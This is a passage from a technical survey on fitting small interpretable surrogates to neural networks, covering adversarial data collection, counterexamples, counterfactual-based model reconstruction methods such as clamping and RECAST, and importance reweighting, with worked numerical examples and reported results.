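Kaushik and colleagues collected their questions against models that did not change. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people collect examples over repeated rounds and update the model after each one. Their task was language inference, in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether another sentence follows from it.

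The study used only ten paragraphs and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, workers wrote 550 sentences under each of three conditions, with no model, with a fixed model to fool, and with a model retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels. For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 difficult new sentences for the same paragraphs without trying them on a model, so its design did not favour any condition.

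For the first four rounds, training on standard sentences produced the most accurate model. In later rounds, sentences that workers wrote to fool a model worked better, especially when that model kept changing. After 20 rounds, training on them gave 26% fewer errors than training on standard sentences, with an accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for humans. The advantage carried over to ALBERT, a model the workers had not tried to fool. ALBERT reached 85.8% accuracy when trained on the sentences written to fool the changing model and 83.1% when trained on the standard sentences.

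Sentences written to fool a model improved performance on ordinary test sentences only when there were enough of them. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples may be hard to learn from, while a large set covers more of the task. This explanation resembles the earlier point about sparse data.

This experiment differs from the question-answering experiment in more than the number of rounds. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 training sentences for each paragraph and tested on the same paragraphs, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions per passage in the BERT sets. Wallace and colleagues also kept sentences that failed to fool the model, so their data are closer to the random set in the question-answering experiment than to the fooling set. By the end, even the data collected with a fixed model were better than the data collected with no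 model, so updating the model cannot explain the whole reversal.

The benefit was also local. The models from all three conditions scored about the same as the starting model on two broader tests of language inference, so twenty rounds of difficult sentences about ten paragraphs had no noticeable effect on performance elsewhere.

The sentences aimed at a model each cost about twice as much as standard ones. Cost matters less for a surrogate because the original network supplies the labels, but a small tree may not be able to use so many examples.

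### Changing the share while holding the amount of data fixed

These experiments used very different shares of difficult examples, so comparing them reveals little about what share is too large. In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) varied the share directly. Their difficult examples were pairs of texts that look almost the same but have different labels, such as a film review and an edited copy with the praise changed to criticism.

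In one experiment, Elangovan and colleagues trained BERT on 2,000 examples to tell positive reviews from negative ones. As they added edited negative reviews, they removed ordinary negative ones to keep the total constant. They tested the model on reviews from Amazon and Yelp, on tweets, and on a "contrast set" of edited film reviews.

| Edited reviews, share of training data | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets | Contrast set |
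|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| 5% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 77.8% | 89.2% |
| 10% | 88.4% | 89.9% | 70.3% | 89.2% |
| 15% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 73.7% | 89.3% |
| 45% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 70.4% | 92.9% |

The smallest share of edited reviews raised accuracy on every test, though barely on Yelp. The largest share gave the best result on the contrast set, but accuracy on the other three tests was lower than with no edited reviews. This pattern would be expected from a trade-off between typical performance and performance on difficult inputs, although the losses were only a few points and accuracy on tweets was just as low with a 10% share.

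The design makes the loss hard to interpret, however. At the largest share of edited reviews, only about a tenth of the ordinary negative reviews were left. The model might have done worse because it saw more edited reviews or because it saw fewer ordinary ones. A global refit keeps the typical inputs in the dataset, so only the first explanation would apply. The loss also depended on the amount of data. With 500 training examples instead of 2,000, accuracy on Amazon and Yelp was slightly higher at the largest share than with no edited reviews.

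Another of their tasks has exact labels, as surrogate fitting does. A text was positive if it contained two keywords from one list and one from another, so a simple program could label any text. Elangovan and colleagues trained a version of BERT for biomedical text on 2,000 abstracts labeled by this rule and tested it on 500,000 others. The smallest share of edited abstracts they tried, about 50 by their formula, raised precision from 32.7% to 48.1%, and larger shares did no better overall. This task reverses the roles in surrogate fitting, because a large network imitates a simple rule. Still, it shows that a few counterexamples can greatly improve performance on typical inputs when the model can represent the right answer but the ordinary data leave it unclear.

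Elangovan and colleagues say they do not know why larger shares stop helping or do harm. Their examples all lie close to the boundary between the two classes, which may have its own effects.

The other experiments suggest that the share of counterexamples in training is, on its own, a poor predictor of how typical performance changes. Counterexamples made up a third of the training data at Dreossi and colleagues' highest first-cycle ratio, and fooling questions made up a third of the combined question-answering set. In both cases the bound on typical loss allows typical performance to fall by about 50 points, but it fell by at most about one. VESPA started half of its episodes from counterexample regions on both control problems, yet return fell on one and rose on the other.

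### Whether varied counterexamples do less harm

Counterexamples from many regions should probably do less damage than the same number from one region, because they are less likely to pull the model in a single direction. There is some evidence that variety makes counterexamples more useful, but very little on whether it protects typical performance.

Dreossi and colleagues compared four ways of searching for images, adding 750 counterexamples from each. On a test set that mixed counterexamples from all four searches, the original detector had a precision of 0.641 and a recall of 0.763. Counterexamples from a search that sampled the generator's settings evenly raised these to 0.798 and 0.883. Those from cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly updates the distribution it draws from, raised precision almost as much, to 0.784, but recall only to 0.787. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the even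 search's better result to the variety of its counterexamples. They report these scores only for sets of counterexamples, so the comparison does not show how each search affected accuracy on ordinary images.

They also found that an analyst can get variety from fewer images by looking for patterns in the failures. For example, a white car seen from behind on a forest road recurred among 500 counterexamples. Using such patterns to choose 250 new images gave a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 0.881 on the mixed set, similar to the results with 750 random counterexamples.

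A more recent experiment with text had a similar result. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four rounds in which people tried to fool a German hate-speech classifier, with methods of finding examples that varied between rounds. The classifier's score rose by almost 20 points both on held-out examples from the same project and on a separate suite of test cases. With the same amount of data, mixing examples from different rounds gave more consistent gains than using one kind alone. Neither test is a sample of ordinary posts, so the classifier could have become worse on those without a drop in either score.

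Wallace and colleagues come closest to linking variety with typical performance, because the researchers who wrote their test sentences were not trying to fool a model. The sentences workers wrote to fool the changing model contained about 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in an equally large set of standard sentences, and they resembled one another less. But they were also longer and more complex, and superficial cues gave away the answer less often. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the standard sentences. Any of these differences could have produced the better result.

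### Capacity, and an experiment still to run on a surrogate

The results are consistent with limited capacity causing the damage. The detector and the language models had plenty of capacity and lost little or nothing on their original test sets when they kept their original training data. The only large loss under that condition was in trees of depth seven. But this comparison is weak because the trees also differed in how they learned, what kind of counterexample they received and how long their training episodes lasted. Trees of the same depth also lost nothing on MountainCar. Testing whether capacity is the cause would require varying a model's capacity while adding the same counterexamples, and none of these experiments did that.

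The surrogate in *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) would suit that test well. It explains a vision transformer, a neural network that classifies images, with a scorecard for each class. An image earns points when certain visual components cover enough of it, and the card accepts the image if the total is high enough. A school bus, for instance, can earn points for its windows, yellow panels and wheels. To find the components, *AtomEx* first fits a more flexible surrogate, a small neural network whose only input is where each component appears.

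Over 20 randomly chosen classes, the flexible surrogate had a fidelity of 98.9% and the scorecards 98.4%, with equal weight given to images the transformer accepts and images it rejects. Most of the rejected images were easy, however, because they showed something quite different from the class. When Tredowicz and colleagues took images from the five classes nearest each target class, the flexible surrogate rejected only 65.3% of those the transformer rejected. For beagles, whose nearest classes are mostly other dogs such as bassets and foxhounds, it rejected only 33.5%.

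They did not refit the surrogates on these images. The training data included about ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, so the five nearest classes supplied only about 50 of roughly 10,000. An analyst could add more images from those classes in several amounts, label them with the transformer, refit the flexible surrogate and the scorecard, and measure fidelity on new images of both kinds.

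Limited capacity would be the likely cause if the scorecard lost fidelity on ordinary images and the flexible surrogate did not. A shortage of data would be more likely if both lost fidelity and adding more ordinary images restored it. Repeating the refit with the same number of images from only one of the five classes would show whether variety matters. Repeating it with the same number of random images would show how much of any change comes from having more data.

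## How points near the decision boundary shift a surrogate

Research on reconstructing a classifier that outsiders can query but not inspect provides more direct evidence about surrogates. The outsiders fit a surrogate to copy a commercial model or to audit one for unfair treatment. Several of these studies add counterfactuals to the surrogate's training data and measure its fidelity.

A counterfactual is an input changed just enough to receive the other output. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant that a slightly higher salary would have been enough.

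### Counterfactuals and counterexamples

A counterfactual, the nearest input that changes the network's output, is not always a counterexample, an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree. In the interval example, the network outputs 0 at x = 0.4, and the nearest input where it outputs 1 is 0.5. The one-threshold surrogate also outputs 1 at 0.5, so this counterfactual is not a counterexample. From x = 0.2, the nearest input where the network outputs 1 is just below 0.12. The surrogate outputs 0 there, so this counterfactual is also a counterexample.

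Counterfactuals and counterexamples both tend to lie near the network's decision boundary, where its output changes. The closest counterfactual lies there by definition. Counterexamples gather there once the surrogate is roughly right, because the two models then disagree mostly on points between their boundaries.

### Why a correctly labelled point can move the boundary the wrong way

Suppose a network outputs 1 (approve) when x is at least 0.5 and 0 (reject) otherwise. The data contain a rejected input at 0.4 and an approved one at 0.6. A surrogate that places its threshold halfway between them matches the network's threshold of 0.5.

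The bank now supplies the rejected input's counterfactual, x = 0.5, which has output 1. The closest pair with different outputs is 0.4 and 0.5, so the threshold moves to 0.45. The surrogate then approves inputs between 0.45 and 0.5, which the network rejects. If typical inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, typical fidelity falls from 100% to 95%. As with the narrow interval earlier, neither a wrong label nor a lack of capacity caused this drop.

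When a surrogate places its boundary halfway between a counterfactual and a rejected input, the boundary always falls on the original model's rejected side, because the counterfactual lies on that model's boundary. This is called decision boundary shift. Neural surrogates tend to shift in the same direction because the usual loss for a point labelled 1 keeps falling as the surrogate's score rises towards 1, so training keeps pushing the surrogate's boundary away from that point.

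*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) proposed fitting surrogates to counterfactuals along with the original queries. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) pointed out that this shifts the boundary by an amount that depends on which inputs are in the data. In the example above, if the rejected input were at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the threshold would be at 0.3. Although the shift reduced the benefit of the counterfactuals, surrogates trained with them as ordinary data still had higher fidelity in the *DualCF* experiments than surrogates trained on the network's outputs for the queries alone.

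To remove the shift, Wang and colleagues also request the counterfactual of each counterfactual. In the example, this second point lies just below 0.5, so the pair puts the threshold almost exactly at 0.5. If the original model is linear, one such pair is enough to recover its boundary, which passes through the midpoint at right angles to the line between the two points.

A bank that explains only its rejections provides counterfactuals only on the approved side of the boundary, so the surrogate has no matching rejected point close to it. An analyst who can query the network can find one by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the counterfactual and the nearest known rejection. The network rejects 0.45, 0.475 and 0.4875, and querying these points would move the surrogate's threshold from 0.45 to about 0.494.

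Repeating the search and repair can also supply counterexamples from the missing side of the boundary. Suppose the data contain a rejected input at 0.4 and an accepted one at 0.7, so the surrogate's threshold starts at 0.55. Every counterexample then lies between 0.5 and 0.55 and has the label 1. If the search returns 0.51, the refit moves the threshold to 0.455, which overshoots the model's threshold of 0.5 and reduces the disagreement only from 5% to 4.5%. The next counterexample must come from the other side. If it is 0.47, the surrogate's threshold moves to 0.49.

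### A loss that stops at the boundary

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, changed the loss to reduce the harm from one-sided counterfactuals. Their surrogates are neural networks that output a score between 0 and 1 and approve an input if the score is at least 0.5. Their method, counterfactual clamping, penalises a counterfactual only while the surrogate scores it below a threshold k, usually 0.5. Ordinary points keep the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct output.

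For a counterfactual with score p, the clamped loss is

−k ln p − (1 − k) ln(1 − p) − h(k) if p ≤ k, and 0 otherwise,

where h(k) is a constant that makes the loss zero at p = k. Setting k to 1 gives the ordinary loss for a point labelled 1. Reweighting would change how much the point counts but would still reward ever higher scores there.

The table compares the clamped loss with two simpler choices. The figures for the plain label of 0.5 leave out a constant that does not affect training.

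| Surrogate's score at the counterfactual | Loss with label 1 | Loss with plain label 0.5 | Clamped loss, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0 |

When a counterfactual is labeled 1, moving the boundary further can still reduce the surrogate's loss after the counterfactual is on the correct side. Clamping removes that further reduction.

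A plain label of 0.5 also removes it, but performed worse than clamping in Dissanayake and Dutta's tests. They suggest this is because the label penalises high scores as well as low ones. Many counterfactuals lie slightly inside the approved region, where the network's own score is above 0.5. Forcing the surrogate's score down to 0.5 there shifts its boundary in the opposite direction, into the approved region.

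The theoretical argument for clamping assumes that neither model's score changes too quickly. Suppose the surrogate and the network give the same score at every counterfactual, and every point on the network's boundary is within a distance δ of a counterfactual. If the two scores change by at most γ and γ′ per unit of distance, they differ by at most (γ + γ′)δ anywhere on that boundary. With γ and γ′ both equal to 2 and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.2. Clamping does not fully satisfy the assumption of equal scores, because it allows the surrogate to score a counterfactual higher than the network does.

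### Results with 400 queries

Dissanayake and Dutta tested clamping on four datasets: Adult Income (whether a person earns over $50,000), COMPAS (whether a defendant reoffends), DCCC (credit card defaults in Taiwan) and HELOC (repayment of home equity loans). For each, they trained a small neural network and reconstructed it from 400 queries and one-sided counterfactuals. The table shows average fidelity over 100 repetitions when the surrogate had the same architecture as the network.

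| Dataset | Test data, label 1 | Test data, clamped | Uniform inputs, label 1 | Uniform inputs, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| DCCC | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Fidelity on the test data measures how closely the surrogate matches the original model on typical applicants. Uniform inputs cover the whole input space evenly, including combinations of features that real applicants rarely have. When the surrogate had an extra layer, clamping still raised fidelity on the test data by three to seven points.

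Both versions use the same counterfactuals, so the gains come from the loss function. These gains are good evidence that training with ordinary labels leaves some of the information in boundary points unused. But the comparison included no surrogate fitted without counterfactuals, so the table doesn't show whether adding boundary points with ordinary labels made the surrogate worse overall.

Having points on both sides of the decision boundary seems to matter at least as much as the choice of loss. On HELOC with 100 queries, clamping with one-sided counterfactuals reached 90% on test data. Using ordinary labels with counterfactuals from both sides reached 94%, and adding the counterfactuals of those counterfactuals raised this to 97%. Clamping on this largest dataset reached 98%. The two-sided versions also had more training points, which may account for part of their advantage.

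### Where clamping did worse

Clamping relies on counterfactuals being close to the boundary, but some generation methods place them well inside the approved region. One such method is C-CHVAE, which uses a neural network to keep its counterfactuals similar to real data. With these counterfactuals on HELOC, clamping lowered fidelity on uniform inputs from 90% to 89% with 100 queries, and from 85% to 78% with 200. On the test data, however, it raised fidelity from 78% to 82% with 200 queries.

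For example, say the network's boundary is again at 0.5, and the data contain a rejected input at 0.4, an accepted one at 0.9 and a counterfactual at 0.7. With an ordinary label, the surrogate's threshold falls halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, at 0.55. With clamping, the counterfactual no longer affects the fit once it is on the approved side, so the threshold can settle halfway between 0.4 and 0.9, at 0.65. The surrogate's disagreement with the network is then 15% instead of 5%.

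The surrogate's architecture can matter too. In one COMPAS test that used 100 queries, the usual close counterfactuals, and a surrogate with an extra layer, clamping raised fidelity from 84% to 91% on test data but lowered it from 94% to 85% on uniform inputs. An analyst who expects the surrogate's inputs to change would need to check fidelity on both.

### RECAST: boundary points as weak members of both classes

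*RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) treats each counterfactual as a less representative sample of both classes, without assuming that it lies on the boundary. The method is meant for auditors who have a small, fixed set of outputs and one-sided counterfactuals and cannot make further queries.

*RECAST* builds a prototype for each class, a cloud of 50 points that is a compromise between the class's own inputs and the counterfactuals. The surrogate then assigns a new input to the class with the nearer prototype. To build the prototype Q for a class, the method minimises

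(1 − λ) × W²(Q, class inputs) + λ × W²(Q, counterfactuals).

Here W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one cloud into the other. The weight λ is B/(A + 2B), where A is the squared distance from the counterfactuals to this class and B is their squared distance to the other class. λ is at most one half, so the counterfactuals never outweigh the class's own inputs.

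Suppose the rejected inputs are all at 0.2, the accepted ones at 0.8 and the counterfactuals at 0.5. Then A and B are both 0.09 and λ is one third for each class. The prototypes lie at 0.3 and 0.7, which puts the boundary at 0.5. If there were as many counterfactuals as accepted inputs, and they counted as full members of the accepted class, the class averages would be 0.2 and 0.65, and the halfway point would be 0.425.

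The method limits the shift but does not force the boundary onto the counterfactuals. If the rejected inputs are at 0.1 instead, the prototypes lie at about 0.21 and 0.68 and the boundary is at 0.444. Class averages would put the boundary at 0.375 with the counterfactuals as full members and at 0.45 without them. An earlier version, *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025), added a term that favoured equal distances from each counterfactual to the two prototypes. That would pull the boundary towards the counterfactuals, which helps only if they are near the network's boundary.

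*RECAST* produces a surrogate that is a linear classifier. The squared distance from an input to a prototype equals the input's squared distance to the prototype's mean plus a constant that depends on the prototype's spread. When the surrogate compares two prototypes, the squared terms in the input cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features. A person could read this classifier if the features were meaningful.

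Zhao and colleagues tested it on Adult Income, COMPAS, HELOC and Californian house prices, with 100 inputs from each class and counterfactuals for the rejected ones. The original models were neural networks, logistic regressions and decision trees. *RECAST* had higher fidelity than both ordinary labels and clamping in 11 of the 12 combinations. These are the results for neural networks:

| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Clamping | *RECAST* |
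|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 80.1% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | 41.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| HELOC | 42.7% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| House prices | 45.9% | 71.6% | 71.2% |

Three of the results for ordinary labels fall below the 50% agreement with the network expected from random guessing. Dissanayake and Dutta had measured 92% on COMPAS with the same approach, although they used more queries. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to preprocessing, because their surrogates scaled and encoded features differently from the network. Some of *RECAST*'s lead may therefore come from handling mismatched features better, not from avoiding boundary shift.

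An ablation gives cleaner evidence that the counterfactuals helped. On Adult Income, removing them lowered fidelity from 90.8% to 81.6%. Replacing the prototypes with simple averages that treated counterfactuals as labelled data gave 82.4%, only 0.8 points better than leaving the counterfactuals out.

The ranking also depends on how the counterfactuals are generated. With DiCE, a generator that can hold chosen features fixed, ordinary labels reached 93.3% on Adult Income, compared with 92.3% for *RECAST* and 90.3% for clamping. In another test, the original model was a logistic regression and each counterfactual was the nearest real input with the opposite output. *RECAST* reached 84.0%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary labels and 51.0% for clamping.

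*RECAST*'s advantage depends on data being scarce. On Adult Income, a decision tree fitted only to ordinary inputs caught up with it at about 1,000 inputs per class. A tree can keep improving as data accumulate by adding splits, which a linear boundary cannot do. For an analyst who can query the network freely, labelling a few thousand typical inputs may be simpler than giving boundary points special treatment.

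### What carries over to trees and rule lists

Boundary shift should affect decision trees too, because standard algorithms place a threshold halfway between neighbouring training values, as in the examples above. Rule lists often contain thresholds chosen from the data, which can shift in the same way. Adding a labelled point just across the boundary would correct either kind of surrogate without changing how it is fitted.

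Clamping is harder to transfer to trees because it needs a score that training can adjust gradually, but a tree's score is constant within each leaf and jumps at the threshold. Dissanayake and Dutta note that trees may not satisfy the limit on how quickly scores change. They did reconstruct a random forest, but with neural surrogates.

In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) fitted tree surrogates to decision trees and random forests, using counterfactuals as ordinary training data. The closest possible counterfactuals usually gave lower fidelity than the looser ones from DiCE, although on COMPAS the difference was small and sometimes reversed after many queries. They attribute the looser counterfactuals' advantage to their greater variety, but boundary shift may also contribute. Suppose the true boundary is at 0.5 and a tree splits midway between a rejected input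 at 0.4 and its counterfactual. A counterfactual at 0.5 puts the threshold at 0.45, while one at 0.58 puts it at 0.49, closer to the true boundary.

Khouna and colleagues also developed a method that places the threshold at the counterfactual instead of halfway to it. The method finds the counterfactual closest to the centre of a region, searching only within that region, and splits the region there. If the region contains no counterfactual, the network's output is the same throughout and the region becomes a leaf.

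In the interval example, the method starts at 0.5, where the network outputs 1. The closest counterfactual is just below 0.5, so the method splits there. In the lower half, it starts at 0.25 and splits at 0.12, then starts at 0.06 and splits at 0.10. Four more searches find no counterfactuals in the remaining regions. After seven searches, the four-leaf tree matches the network exactly, whereas halfway thresholds could only approximate it.

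For original models made of trees, Khouna and colleagues prove that this always produces an exact copy. Copying a random forest of 100 trees trained on COMPAS, with about 6,900 nodes in total, took an average of 130 queries. In the worst case, however, the number of queries grows with the product of each feature's number of thresholds. The method also needs a solver that can find the closest counterfactual in a region and prove when there is none.

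A surrogate tree would generally not copy a neural network exactly. If the network approves an input when two features add up to more than 1, its boundary is diagonal, and a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate it with steps. More splits can make the steps smaller but never remove them. The analyst has to stop when the tree reaches its permitted size, and the inputs between the steps and the diagonal remain counterexamples.

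## Reweighting the counterexamples

A surrogate too small to match the network everywhere will always have some counterexamples, so the analyst has to decide how much these should count relative to typical inputs. Reweighting sets this balance by multiplying the loss at each training point by a chosen weight, without changing the labels.

If each of n typical points has weight 1 and each of m counterexamples has weight w, the counterexample share is

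α = wm/(n + wm).

### Holding the counterexample share fixed

The simplest scheme fixes α in advance, so that the counterexamples' total influence does not grow from round to round. Each counterexample then has a weight of w = αn/((1 − α)m). Suppose there are 1,000 typical points and the analyst sets α at 10%. After twenty rounds of 20 counterexamples, each counterexample has a weight of about 0.28. Agreement on typical points can still fall by at most α/(1 − α), or about 11 percentage points, whereas equal weights would have raised that limit to 40.

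The analyst can instead leave every weight at 1 and use the network to label more typical inputs. Keeping 400 counterexamples at a 10% share takes 3,600 typical points, which means 2,600 new queries. On average the two methods give the same objective, but the new points also show where a correction should stop. In the sparse-data example, the tree fitted all 21 points but still output 1 on too wide a strip around 0.11. Adding typical inputs close to 0.11 would narrow that strip, while lowering the counterexample's weight would not.

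A fixed share protects typical agreement only if the loss at each point is bounded, as 0-1 loss is. In the clipped-line example, where the fit minimised squared loss, one counterexample among 100 typical points had a share of 1% but pulled the slope from 1 to 0.33. The share must also be fairly small. VESPA's half-and-half mixture of starting states corresponds to an α of 50%, where the limit on the drop in typical agreement is 100 percentage points and so rules nothing out.

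Rare problems can also receive too little weight when most counterexamples come from common ones. If 396 of the 400 counterexamples come from one region and four from another, those four together weigh about as much as one typical point. Splitting the counterexamples' share of the weight equally between the two regions would raise the weight of each of the four from 0.28 to about 14, but the analyst must first recognise that there are two regions.

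### Importance weights and what full correction undoes

Importance weighting chooses the weights so that the training data stand in for typical inputs. Let p(x) be the density of typical inputs at x and q(x) the density of the training data. Each point gets the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Inputs that are overrepresented in the training data therefore count for less, and the weighted training loss equals the typical loss on average. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that these weights give the best fit in large samples when the model cannot represent the true function. When it can, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two.

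Importance weights are often unreliable because the ratio can be enormous where training data are scarce, so that a few points dominate the fit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) avoids this by comparing p with a mixture that contains p, which keeps the ratio bounded. A global refit has such a mixture already, because it keeps the typical inputs. If c(x) is the density of the counterexamples, then q = (1 − α)p + αc, and

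p/q ≤ 1/(1 − α).

*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) gives the general form of this bound and recommends including p in the mixture as a defensive measure. If counterexamples make up 50% of the mixture, no weight can exceed 2.

In the interval example, suppose the data contain 1,000 typical points and 1,000 counterexamples spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.12. The training density is 0.5 outside the interval and 25.5 inside it, so points outside get a weight of 2 and points inside get about 0.04. Together, the points inside carry 2% of the total weight, which is the interval's share of typical inputs. A threshold at 0.5 has a weighted error of 2% and a threshold at 0.10 has 38%, so the refit returns the original surrogate, which is wrong on all 1,000 counterexamples.

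Full correction therefore protects fidelity on typical inputs because it no longer pushes the fit to correct rare errors. The extra points are still useful if the surrogate can have more thresholds, because they locate the edges of the interval precisely. They don't help in the clipped-line example, where no typical input lies at x = 10, so p is zero there and the counterexample gets no weight.

The analyst can apply a partial correction by raising each weight to a power between 0 (equal weights) and 1 (full correction). In the interval example, any power above about 0.25 leaves the threshold at 0.5, and any lower power moves it to 0.10.

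### Weights for points that a search has chosen

The formula p/q requires the analyst to know q, and a search for counterexamples rarely comes with a density. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that need only the probability with which the search selected each point. Active learning means choosing which inputs to label, usually the ones expected to be most informative. The learner picks M points, one at a time, from a pool of N typical inputs. If the jth point had probability q of being the next choice, its weight is

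1 + (N − M)/(N − j) × (1/((N − j + 1)q) − 1).

This estimator, called LURE, gives every point a weight of 1 if the choices are uniformly random. A simpler version, PURE, is also unbiased but gives earlier choices more weight. With 100 uniformly random choices from a pool of 1,000, PURE gives the first point a weight of 1.099 and the last 0.901.

Every point still in the pool must have some chance of selection. A search that returns only disagreements breaks this condition. The current surrogate has no loss on the inputs the search never returns, but a refitted surrogate may get them wrong, and the weighted estimate would miss those errors. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time and otherwise taking whatever the search returns. If the analyst again chooses 100 points from 1,000 and picks at random 10% of the time, the first point has a weight of about 0.1 if the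 search proposed it and about 9.1 otherwise.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression but slightly harmed Bayesian neural networks that classified images. They explain that choosing hard points raises the training loss relative to the typical loss, while overfitting lowers it. In a flexible network these two biases partly cancel, so removing only the first can leave a worse model. A linear regression on a few features overfits little, so the correction helps. Small surrogates are closer to the linear regression than to the flexible network.

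An analyst who can label the whole pool does not need these weights for fitting or evaluation. When queries are limited, the weights may be safest in evaluation, where Farquhar and colleagues expect them to usually help. Points found by the search can then help estimate typical fidelity, provided the analyst records the selection probabilities and does not use those points to fit the surrogate.

### Why weights can stop mattering in flexible models

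Weights matter when a model must get some points wrong, because they determine which ones. If the model can get every training point right, changing the weights may have no effect. In the three-feature example from Raghunathan and colleagues, the smallest coefficients that fit both points are the same for any positive weights.

Byrd and Lipton tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), using neural networks that distinguished cats from dogs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs, but Byrd and Lipton found no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. L2 regularisation,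 which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, another form of regularisation, did not.

Removing some of the training images of one class changed the networks' predictions, and using weights to compensate did not reverse this. For a surrogate flexible enough to fit all its data, labelling additional typical inputs is therefore a more reliable way to control the share of counterexamples than lowering their weights.

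Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical account of this finding in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Giving a point a whole-number weight amounts to repeating it that many times. A threshold placed halfway between a rejected input at 0.4 and an approved one at 0.6 stays at 0.5 even if the approved point appears a hundred times. In linear classifiers that can separate the data, training with the usual cross-entropy loss eventually produces a boundary of this kind.

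*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training. For linear models with more coefficients than data points, each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the coefficients. Only one set of coefficients reachable this way fits every point exactly, so training ends there whatever the weights. The paper proves a similar result for very wide neural networks. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

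Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem in classification to the loss function. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as a point moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the distance. Like clamping, this works by changing the shape of the loss. In one dimension, using the new loss is roughly like minimising the sum of each point's weight divided by its distance from the threshold. Giving the approved point at 0.6 a weight of 4 would then move the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.47. In their experiments on image classifiers, the new loss with weights beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

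Another option is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten. Without reweighting, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, it was learning all four at a similar rate by step 70. Their simplified model reaches the same end point with or without reweighting.

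Between these extremes, weights work but may have to be larger than usual. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied linear classifiers with fewer parameters than training points. Let π be the share of the rarer class, r the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ the number of parameters per training point. To equalise the error on the two classes, the rare class needs the weight

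r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

For a linear surrogate with 20 features and 100 training points, δ is 0.2. If a fifth of the points are in the rare class, the usual weight is r = 4, but the formula gives 7. When δ is 2π or more, no finite weight equalises the errors. The formula assumes squared loss and normally distributed features, and is exact only for very large problems, so for a real surrogate it indicates only the direction in which to adjust the weight. In the same analysis, weighting gave lower error than discarding common examples until the classes were equal in size.

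Most readable surrogates are too small to fit all their training data without error, so weights affect them. The exceptions are surrogates with too little data for their capacity, such as a linear model with thousands of features.

### Weighting by the cost of an error

An analyst may care more about some errors than others, regardless of how common they are. In the interval example, suppose an error between 0.10 and 0.12 counts r times as much as any other. The average weighted error is then 0.02r with the threshold at 0.5 and 0.38 with the threshold at 0.10, so moving the threshold to 0.10 is worthwhile if r is greater than 19. Typical fidelity still falls to 62%, but the analyst has accepted that loss for a stated reason.

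VIPER estimates such costs automatically for control policies. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it to turn a neural policy into a decision tree small enough to verify. It uses the network's Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the total future reward for taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the corresponding total when the network also chooses the first action. The weight of a state is

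V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions.

Suppose a policy balancing a pole is expected to earn 100 more steps of reward from a given state. If the worst push would reduce this to 99, the state has a weight of 1. If the worst push would drop the pole at once, the weight is 100.

VIPER adds one step to the DAgger loop. Before each refit, it draws a new training set from all the states collected so far, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This lets it fit the tree using CART's standard loss.

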